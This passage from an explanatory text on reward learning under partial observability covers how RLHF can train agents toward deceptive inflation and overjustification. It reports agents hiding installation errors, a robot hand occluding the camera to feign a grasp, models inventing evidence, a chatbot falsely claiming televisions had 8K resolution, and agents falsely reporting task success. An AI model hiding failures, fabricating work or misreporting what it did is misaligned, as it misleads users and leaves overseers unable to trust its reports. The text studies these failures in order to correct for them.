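Evaluators who can't see what separates two answers usually make an assumption about what they can't see rather than pick at random, and many of them make the same assumption. For example, if an installation log contains no error message, most people will assume that nothing failed. When a shared assumption is wrong, it biases their choices in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out over many comparisons as random picks would.

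The comparison formula leaves no place for such assumptions:

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

An evaluator can respond to the true returns, G(A) and G(B), only if she saw every state that affects them. Lang and colleagues point out that this full-observation assumption already fails for ordinary chatbots. When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, the user who clicks thumbs-up hasn't seen the pages it drew on. As agents take on longer tasks, people also have less time to check everything the agents do.

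### Whose view is blocked

Reward learning can also go wrong when a demonstrator doesn't see something important, like the person who crossed the rug because a sofa hid its rucked-up edge. Here the machine misreads the demonstrator's choice about what to do, whereas an evaluator judges what somebody else has already done.

Sometimes the machine has the incomplete view. A camera pointed at the table records that the tea arrived but not which way the person walked. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies this problem in chatbots, which receive a user's words and clicks but not the beliefs and goals behind them. A reward model that uses only the latest message must give the same score in two conversations whose latest messages are identical, even if the users want different things. A model that estimates the user's hidden state from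 the whole history can tell them apart.

A person can also see everything and still be wrong about how the world works. A newcomer who thinks the rug is safe can judge a complete trip correctly, because she can see whether the tea spilled. Her mistake matters if the clip ends while the robot is still on the rug, or if she judges the decision instead of the outcome. It also matters when part of the trip is out of sight, because she'll guess what happened there from her beliefs about rugs.

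Lang and colleagues study the case in which the agent sees everything and the evaluator doesn't.

### From observations to beliefs

In the main example, an agent is setting up a computer. It has installed the graphics card drivers and can now install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. It can try the installation and log any error, try it with an extra instruction that discards error messages, or stop. The evaluator reads only the log.

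| What happened | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | Drivers installed | −4 − r |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |

Here r is how much the evaluator minds the agent hiding an error. There is no discounting.

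The evaluator sees *observations*, and trajectory s produces the observation sequence O(s). From an observation sequence o, she forms a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each trajectory. The *belief matrix* B has a row of these probabilities for each observation sequence and a column for each trajectory, and each row adds up to one. When only the drivers appear in the log, she can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. In her row for that log, the hidden failure has probability h, which measures her suspicion, and stopping has probability 1 − h.

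Multiplying B by the column of returns gives the return she expects from each log. With r = 1 and h = 0.5, the log that mentions only the drivers is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to her. Lang and colleagues assume that she is Boltzmann-rational about these expected returns:

P(o over o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

This is a reward-rational choice in Jeon and colleagues' sense, where the evaluator's belief is the grounding function. Full observation is the special case in which each observation sequence fits only one trajectory and she knows which one.

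Now suppose a developer applies ordinary RLHF to her choices. The developer assumes that she compared s with s′, when in fact she compared O(s) with O(s′). With unlimited data, running the usual formula backwards gives

(1/β) log(p / (1 − p)) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′))

so the reward model learns, up to a constant, the *observed return*

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

which is the return that the trajectory appears to have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the trouble to the fact that the reward model reads entire trajectories while the person's view is obstructed. In the example, the hidden failure has a true return of −5 and an observed return of −2. A logged failure has −4 for both, so hiding the failure looks better than reporting it.

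Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs, the policy's average observed return, instead of J, its average true return. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization leads to the same policy, because its implicit reward also has to match the evaluator's choices.

### Two kinds of error and a theorem

The evaluator can be wrong about a trajectory in two directions:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

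underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

With r = 1 and h = 0.5, she overestimates a hidden failure by 3 and underestimates stopping by 3, the latter because she suspects that the agent may be hiding something. Averaging these errors over the trajectories a policy produces gives its average overestimation, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation, Ē⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with a reference policy:

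- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy, and a lower J.

A policy that inflates deceptively looks better to the evaluator and makes her overestimate it more. An overjustifying policy gives her less reason to underrate it, but does so by giving up something she would rather it kept. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much got done, when fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can meet either one without any plan to deceive.

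Their theorem compares a policy π_obs, which maximises J_obs but not J, with a policy π*, which maximises J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is non-zero for any trajectory, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

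Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy π_obs looks better than π* and is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. Replacing J_obs − J with the errors for each policy and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs causes more overestimation and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs causes less underestimation and is worse, which is overjustification.

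The argument doesn't depend on what the evaluator believes, so it applies to careful evaluators as well as gullible ones. It also applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, even if neither is optimal. But it doesn't determine how large the loss is. Overestimation also isn't by itself a sign of a bad policy. In one of Lang and colleagues' smaller examples, the evaluator overrates an action because she can't tell it from a better one, but the action is still the best available.

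### Hidden error messages

In the CUDA example, each policy's value depends on how likely the installation is to succeed. The table sets r = 1 and shows two levels of suspicion.

| Chance of success | Policy after installing the drivers | True value | Observed value, h = 0.5 | Observed value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Try, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
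| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, discard errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At a 50 percent chance of success, the agent should try and log any error. But if h = 0.5, discarding errors looks best, so RLHF trains the agent to discard them. The evaluator then overestimates the agent by 1.5 on average, and this is deceptive inflation. The agent gains by discarding errors whenever a log that mentions only the drivers looks better than one that contains an error:

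1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent learns to report its failures only if the evaluator is at least 83 percent sure that such a log conceals one. This threshold is lower for an evaluator who minds concealment more, falling to 10 percent with r = 45.

When the installation has a 10 percent chance of success, the agent should stop. An evaluator with h = 0.5 again trains it to discard errors. An evaluator with h = 0.9 trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to log the error, because stopping would look like a cover-up. This overjustification lowers the true value by 3.5. No level of suspicion trains the agent to stop, because discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator. Nine times in ten it leaves the same log as stopping, and otherwise the log shows a success.

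More suspicion therefore solves the problem when the installation is worth trying. When it isn't, more suspicion replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

### Verbose logs

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation logs nothing. A verbose setting logs successes too, but the output is long and the evaluator would rather not read it.

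From the point where Python is in place, the return is 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose one, −1 for a failure and 0 for stopping. When the log has nothing about NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability d to a quiet success and 1 − d to the agent having stopped, so d measures her trust. With r = 1 and a 50 percent chance of success, the values are as follows.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Observed value, d = 0.1 | Observed value, d = 0.9 |
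|---|---|---|---|
| Try with default logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A distrustful evaluator trains the agent to use verbose logging, which is overjustification. A trusting one trains it to stop and take credit for work it didn't do. The switch comes where the two look equally good, which for a chance of success p is at

d = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

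or 30 percent here. Above that, stopping counts as both kinds of failure at once. It makes the evaluator overestimate the agent by 5d on average, and it also removes the underestimation that default logging would have caused, at a cost of 2 in true value.

Default logging is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it. When default logging succeeds, it produces the same log as stopping, and when it fails, it produces an error.

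Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by fitting reward models to a simulated evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for each. The formula correctly predicted where the agent's behaviour switched in every setting of the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy one. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't test whether people form beliefs as the simulated evaluator does.

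### How much depends on the premises

Observations are often random, for instance when someone spot-checks an agent's work. The theorem then no longer describes what RLHF learns, because the data average the evaluators' choice probabilities rather than the returns they perceive. Suppose a run with a hidden failure appears to have a return of 1 to evaluators who miss the failure and −9 to those who catch it. If half of them catch it, the average perceived return is −4. When the alternative is worth 0 and β = 1, those who miss the failure choose the failed run 73 percent of the time and those who catch it almost never do, so it is chosen 37 percent of the time overall. Fitting a reward model to this comparison gives the failed run a return of −0.55 instead of −4. Random checks can therefore deter an agent much less than the size of the penalty suggests.

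The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With less data, the reward model has to generalise, and this might help. Its input is the full trajectory, including the instruction that discards errors, so after training on many logged failures with low ratings, it may also give hidden failures a low rating. More comparisons would remove this accidental benefit, because the evaluator doesn't rate hidden failures that low.

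Boltzmann rationality is a generous assumption, because few people calculate an expected return over every possible trajectory. Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model. They also show that an evaluator can't always fix them by answering differently. In a version of their example, a chatbot asked to summarise a report can read it, make up a plausible summary, or announce that the file won't open. Reading leads to the best result, but occasionally the file really won't open. The evaluator sees only what the chatbot writes and can't distinguish a real summary from an invented one, so the reward model must score both the same. If that score is higher than the score for the announcement, inventing a summary is the best policy, because it never ends in an error. If it is lower, always announcing an error is best. So reading is never the only best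 policy, whatever the evaluator answers.

Another premise is that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while the policy changes. Suppose instead that she knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J. The average of her estimates over all the logs that a policy produces is

Σ P(o | π) E[G | o, π] = E[G | π]

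and the right-hand side is the policy's true value. Take the agent that always discards errors, with a 50 percent chance of installing CUDA. An evaluator who knows this policy knows that a log mentioning only the drivers means a failure. Her suspicion is 100 percent, so the policy's observed value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, which is also its true value. Logging errors is worth 3.5, so she would train the agent to log them. She could do this even without reading any logs, by working out what each policy is worth. She may still misjudge individual runs, but those errors cancel over the policy as a whole.

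This isn't a realistic solution, because developers collect feedback to find out how good the policy is, and the policy keeps changing during training. An evaluator whose beliefs lag behind might alternate between suspicion and trust. Once she learns of enough hidden failures, her suspicion passes 83 percent and the agent learns to log its errors. From then on, a log that mentions only the drivers means that the agent stopped, so her suspicion falls and hiding errors becomes worthwhile again.

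### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object from people's comparisons of short video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A hand in front of the object produced nearly the same image as a hand around it, and in terms of the belief matrix, evaluators gave most of the probability to the grasp.

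OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The lines changed what evaluators could observe, and the evaluators didn't have to become more suspicious. OpenAI gives no figures for how often people were fooled, so the case shows the problem can happen but not how common it is.

### Tests with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before RLHF and 250 after it, without knowing which was which.

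The 35 evaluators for the question task were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork. They had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run tests. With more time, both groups could in principle have checked everything. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements.

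For the question task, they trained one version with a reward model fitted to earlier judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

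| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, although people approved of their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an increase in hard questions can't explain its figures. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

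After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

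### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the training and found that the code had cut the passages so short that, for about 87 percent of the questions, the model lacked the information to find the right answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they had no way to check the arguments they scored. The model could therefore earn more reward by sounding convincing but not by being right. In the reruns, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

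Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question task with the general kind of reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other reward model.

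*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short.

The reply is reasonable as a description of some training, but the original paper presented its method as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. The human measurements are still informative, because people did accept more wrong answers after this training. For the question task, they show what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth and the model mostly can't find it. They are weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can check the facts. The programming result is more robust, because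 the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this truncation explained most of the effect.

### When the chatbot knows and the user does not

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the situation in Lang and colleagues' theorem. A chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot has a full table of prices and features, which the customer can't see. After the conversation, the customer buys something or leaves, and the developers train the chatbot on how satisfied the customer is at that moment. Another language model simulates the customers during training.

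The simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the value they got from their purchases fell, and eventually they were worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although none did. This is deceptive inflation by an agent that had the correct information. When the customers saw how their purchases turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and value rose together. Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

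Agents also commonly misreport their work outside such experiments. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database records whether each task was done. Agents designed to announce when they have finished falsely reported success in 75.8 percent of their failures, and the rate ranged from 13 to 89 percent depending on the model. Language models that judged the agents' work tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. We can't tell from these figures whether training on feedback caused the false reports, but an evaluator who reads only the final message would reward them.

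Even expert reviewers can miss many such mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that grades teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct outputs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours mistakes people overlook, because it rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it. Wen and colleagues saw signs of this in their programming task, where the trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. The errors planted in *EduPanel* had not been through such training, so reviewers may catch an even smaller share of the errors that remain after it.

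## Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Ordinary RLHF treats an evaluator's choice as a judgement of what the agent did, although she could only judge what she believed it did. A developer who knew her beliefs could correct for this. If she approves of a log because she thinks the installation succeeded, her approval should count as evidence that she likes successful installations, not that she likes the hidden failure that produced the log. Lang and colleagues worked out how much a machine could learn this way from unlimited comparisons if it had the evaluator's exact belief matrix, B.

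### Changes that no choice reveals

Suppose a robot has to clear toys off a living-room floor. It can put them in a box or push them under the sofa, and a parent judges the result from a photograph that looks the same either way. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Her choices show that a photograph of a clear floor is worth 4 to her, on a scale where an untouched room is worth 0. The robot can infer that the two outcomes are worth 4 on average, but many pairs of values have that average.

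| Return for the box | Return for the sofa | Average | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | Use the box |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Push them under the sofa |

More photographs won't help, because each one leaves her with the same even odds. Raising the return for the box by 4 and lowering the return for the sofa by 4 doesn't change any of her choices. The set of all changes to the returns that leave her choices the same in this way is the *kernel* of B, written ker B. A change is in the kernel if it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation she could make, so the kernel depends on those beliefs. If she thought the box three times as likely as the sofa, raising the box's return by 1 would cancel out lowering the sofa's by 3.

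The machine can reject some invisible changes because no reward function could produce them. A return is a sum of rewards for states, and trajectories share states, so their returns can't vary independently. Suppose a robot cleans either the kitchen or the bathroom, and then either the hall or the stairs. Without discounting, the returns for kitchen–hall and bathroom–stairs must have the same sum as those for kitchen–stairs and bathroom–hall, because both pairs contain all four rooms. No rewards for the rooms could therefore give a return of 1 for kitchen–hall and 0 for the other three. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the operation that turns a reward function into a list of returns. The *image* of Γ, im Γ, is the set of all lists it can produce.

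Their theorem says that a list of returns G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true returns G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is in both ker B and im Γ. They call the overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ, the *ambiguity*.

The proof starts from the fact that the choices determine every gap in expected return. If G̃ and G predict the same choices, they therefore give the same gap between every two observations, and the evaluator's expected returns under them can differ only by a constant, c. Each row of B sums to one, so subtracting c from every return also subtracts c from every expectation. This means G̃ − G − c averages to zero for every observation, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G both come from reward functions and a constant reward in every state produces a constant return. Conversely, adding a constant and any element of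 ker B ∩ im Γ to G leaves every choice probability unchanged.

If the evaluator sees everything, the theorem reduces to the earlier result that comparisons of full trajectories determine returns up to a constant. If the evaluator sees only part of a trajectory, other changes to the returns may also leave the comparisons the same. Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter which policy is best.

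### How other logs can help

In the verbose-log example, a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent stopped. The machine can separate the two by using other logs:

1. Doing nothing leaves an empty log. Set its return to 0.
2. Trying to install NumPy before Python fails and logs an error, for a return of −1. An error therefore costs 1.
3. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy logs both events. Call this return x − 1. Without the error it would be x, so installing Python and stopping is worth x.
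4. The ambiguous log is worth x + 5d to the evaluator, where d is the probability she gives to a quiet success. The machine has x and d, so it can work out that a quiet success is worth x + 5.

These subtractions are possible because the same error state occurs both with and without Python. Lang and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in this example is zero, as long as d is neither 0 nor 1.

In the hidden-error example, CUDA can install successfully in two ways, one where the agent would have logged an error and one where it would have discarded it. Both successes leave the same log and have a return of 11. Each occurs in only one trajectory, so no other log can help the machine tell them apart. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the machine might infer a return of 10 for a success with logging and 12 for a success with discarding. With a 50 percent chance of success, logging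 errors would then appear to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.0, and discarding them 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The true values are 3.5 for logging and 3.0 for discarding, so the machine would train the agent to hide its errors despite having a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

Differences in duration can also separate events that look alike. Suppose a robot sometimes disappears into either the kitchen or the garage. When it is gone for one minute, the evaluator gives the kitchen a probability of 80 percent, and when it is gone for two, 50 percent. If her choices show that a one-minute absence is worth 3.4 and a two-minute absence 5, then

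0.8K + 0.2L = 3.4

0.5 × 2K + 0.5 × 2L = 5

where K and L are the rewards for a minute in the kitchen and the garage. The only solution is K = 4 and L = 1, although she never saw the robot in either room.

### Random mistakes

The machine can also correct for some random errors of perception, even without a record of what the evaluator saw each time. Suppose a robot either scrubs a pan, for a return of 2, or only rinses it, for a return of −1. The evaluator glances at the pan and gets the right impression two times in three. She knows her error rate and initially thinks scrubbing and rinsing are equally likely, so she expects a return of 1 if the pan looks scrubbed and 0 if it looks rinsed.

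With β = 1, she prefers a pan that looks scrubbed to one that looks rinsed 73 percent of the time. But a scrubbed pan and a rinsed one often look the same to her, and sometimes the scrubbed one looks rinsed and the rinsed one looks scrubbed. So she picks the scrubbed pan only 58 percent of the time, and ordinary RLHF would infer a gap in return of 0.31. A machine that has her error rates can work backwards from 58 percent to 73 percent, then to a gap of 1 in the return she expects, and finally to the true gap of 3. The photograph of the living-room floor is different because it contains no information about where the toys went.

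### Training a belief-aware reward model

To use the evaluator's beliefs in training, a developer replaces the predicted return of each trajectory in the usual loss with the return she would expect from what she saw:

loss = −Σ log σ(β((B·Ĝ)(preferred) − (B·Ĝ)(other)))

With unlimited data, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those the theorem allows. Lang and colleagues tested the loss on four versions of the terminal examples in which ordinary RLHF fails. A simulated evaluator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. The reward model was a list with one number for each state, and the researchers computed the best policy for it.

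| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | h = 0.5 | Discard errors | Discard errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | h = 0.9 | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | d = 0.9 | Stop | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | d = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

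As before, h is the evaluator's suspicion that the agent hid a failure. Modelling her beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. In the second row, that policy makes her underestimate the agent by 5.4, but the reward model attributes her low rating to suspicion rather than to a dislike of stopping.

Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. The second row has the same ambiguity, and they consider its success luck. Only the two NumPy results are evidence that the correction is dependable, and both relied on exact beliefs and noise-free probabilities.

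Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can lead to a worse choice than ordinary RLHF would make. Suppose the box and the sofa are each truly worth 4, and the robot can also put the toys on a shelf, which looks different in the photograph and is worth 5. Ordinary RLHF values the box and the sofa at 4 each and correctly chooses the shelf. A belief-aware machine might infer values of 8 for the box and 0 for the sofa, and so choose the box. Lang and colleagues give an example of this form and call for algorithms that find safe candidates or act conservatively when the candidates conflict. A robot that judged each action by its worst plausible return, as in inverse reward design, would choose the shelf.

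### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

No developer would have the exact belief matrix. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it lead to small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the ambiguity is zero:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. ρ is the size of the error in B, and Q is a number that depends only on the true B. For the bound to hold, ρ must also be below a limit that depends on B. Q is large, and the limit on ρ is small, when very different returns would lead to almost the same expectations. The same bound applies to the error in the value of any policy.

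In the pan example, suppose the machine now has a record of each impression but assumes that the evaluator is 65.7 percent confident in her impressions when she is really 66.7 percent confident. It would infer a gap of 3.19 instead of 3. If she were only 52 percent confident and the machine assumed 51 percent, it would infer a gap of 6.

The theorem is reassuring about very small errors, but its bound is loose. For the first of these two mistakes, it allows an error almost 20 times the size of the returns. A sharper bound, which Lang and colleagues prove for square, invertible matrices like this one, allows 36 percent, and the actual error is 6 percent.

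### Beliefs about features

A more basic objection is that nobody has beliefs about entire sequences of states. If an agent takes 100 steps and each step has ten possible outcomes, the belief matrix needs 10¹⁰⁰ columns. An evaluator reading the agent's final report instead wonders whether the code works and whether it is safe. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling people's expectations about the aspects of a state that affect reward.

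*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops that suggestion. It describes a trajectory by its *features*, such as whether a program works or contains a security vulnerability, and assumes that the evaluator attaches a fixed value to each:

true return = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

evaluator's rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

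The values are the same in both lines, so a machine can infer them from the ratings and then apply them to what actually happened. The paper illustrates this with a coding agent whose evaluator overlooks a vulnerability. Here is a simplified version with ratings filled in.

| Program | Actual features | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, simple | Works, simple | 6 |
| B | Works, vulnerable | Works | 5 |
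| C | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −5 |

The machine has a model of what the evaluator believed about each program. It infers from B that working code is worth 5, from A that simplicity is worth 1, and from C that a vulnerability is worth −10. It can then correct the return for B from 5 to −5. An ordinary reward model that used only the actual features would have to give B and C the same score, about 0.

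Without program C, the ratings would be consistent with any value for a vulnerability, including a positive one. The paper calls a belief model *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity about the returns. This holds if the actual features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes the rated trajectories have. So the evaluator must sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters, but she doesn't have to notice it every time.

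Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. In another of the paper's examples, an evaluator watches a robot hand and a button from one side and can't tell some scenes from their mirror images. If a scene and its mirror image can have different rewards, the machine can raise one and lower the other without changing any rating. Requiring the two rewards to be equal removes that ambiguity.

### When a substitute model is good enough

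The machine still needs a correct model of which features the evaluator uses and when she notices them. The paper relaxes this requirement by allowing a substitute model that *covers* hers, meaning that for any values she might attach to her features, the substitute can reproduce both her ratings and the true returns. If the substitute is also complete, any values that fit her ratings will give the correct returns.

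A substitute covers the evaluator's model if weighted sums of its features give hers, with the same weights for actual and believed features. Suppose she thinks only of "vulnerabilities", while the substitute counts injection flaws and memory flaws separately. Her feature is then the sum of the two counts. If she never notices memory flaws, the substitute's description of her beliefs must leave them out, even though its description of the program includes them.

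A more detailed substitute is more likely to cover her model, but it can also introduce ambiguity. If she notices only injection flaws, the machine can't infer the separate value of memory flaws from her ratings, and would have to assume that she dislikes both kinds equally. The theory also requires the substitute to cover her model exactly, and the paper leaves approximate coverage to future work.

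### Pretrained networks as belief models

The paper's practical proposal is to use a pretrained language model as the substitute. When such a network reads a text, it computes thousands of internal numbers, and researchers have found that weighted sums of these often correspond to concepts people recognise. The proposal takes these numbers as features and has three steps:

1. Give the network what the evaluator saw, and adjust it so that its internal numbers reflect what she would believe.
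2. Fit one weight per internal number, so that the weighted sum predicts her ratings.
3. Give the unadjusted network the complete record of what the agent did, and apply the same weights to get the return.

The first step is the most speculative. If the evaluator only lacks information, the network may need no adjustment, because it lacks the same information when its input is limited to what she saw. The method is then nearly ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives the log during training and the complete record only afterwards. The network must still infer the same things she does about what a bare log leaves out.

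When the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it, the network has to miss what she misses. The paper suggests prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. But a network can imitate a mistaken person in its answers while its internal numbers still represent the truth. For program B, those numbers might include the vulnerability she missed. The machine would then interpret her rating of 5 as approval of vulnerable code, which is the error the method was meant to prevent.

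In the third step, the network must recognise problems that the evaluator misses, so it must be more capable than she is. The paper offers all this as a preliminary idea for experiments to test.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to agents that hold open-ended conversations and use tools. A developer can list everything a short log might conceal in the terminal examples, but nobody could write that list for an agent that reads forty web pages before recommending a mortgage. This objection is strong against belief matrices and hand-written lists of features. It is weaker against the pretrained-network proposal, where nobody writes the beliefs down, though the network still has to represent the evaluator's blind spots accurately.

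Li and colleagues train a second language model, the monitor, to flag deception in the complete record of the agent's work, which avoids modelling the evaluator's beliefs. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one. In role-playing tests, this method beat the strongest alternative by 26 percent at reducing deception. The method depends on a verifier that can usually tell a true accusation from a false one.

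### Looking more closely, or asking

A developer could also pay for some complete inspections and use cheaper partial ones for the rest. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix. In the living-room example, suppose the parent visits a few rooms where the robot used the box, and the developer infers from her choices that this outcome is worth 8. The photographs have already fixed the average at 4, so the sofa outcome must be worth 0. A developer can therefore use a belief model to decide which inspections to pay for. Without one, the developer would need complete inspections of both outcomes, but wouldn't need to know what the parent imagines when she looks at a photograph.

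Another option is to let the evaluator question the AI about whatever she can't see. If its answers were reliable, her feedback would be close to feedback from full observation, and the developer wouldn't need to model her beliefs. But the developer would need access to what the AI has represented internally and a way to translate it into terms the evaluator understands. Lang and colleagues compare this to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the then unsolved problem of getting a model to report the information it has represented. Asking the agent whether CUDA installed is not enough, because if its reward depends on the evaluator's approval and she can't check the answer, it can raise its reward as much by answering falsely as by discarding the error message.

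## Learning the reward while acting with the person

If an agent's payoff were the person's true reward, regardless of how its work looked to her, the agent would have no reason to give false answers to win her approval. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a two-player game, which later papers mostly call an *assistance game*.

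The game is an MDP in which a person and a machine both act, and their actions together affect the next state. The reward function has a parameter, θ, that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a prior over it. Both receive the same reward, but the machine often can't observe it, so it treats her actions as evidence about θ, and her approval is not itself a reward.

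A robot that shares a person's reward should help her get what she wants rather than imitate her. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to make coffee for itself. In the game, the person will teach and the robot will ask questions when doing so raises their shared reward, even though the rules require neither.

### One planner for two players

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. In this game only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, such as "make whichever item you prefer". The coordinator then observes her action and updates a posterior over θ.

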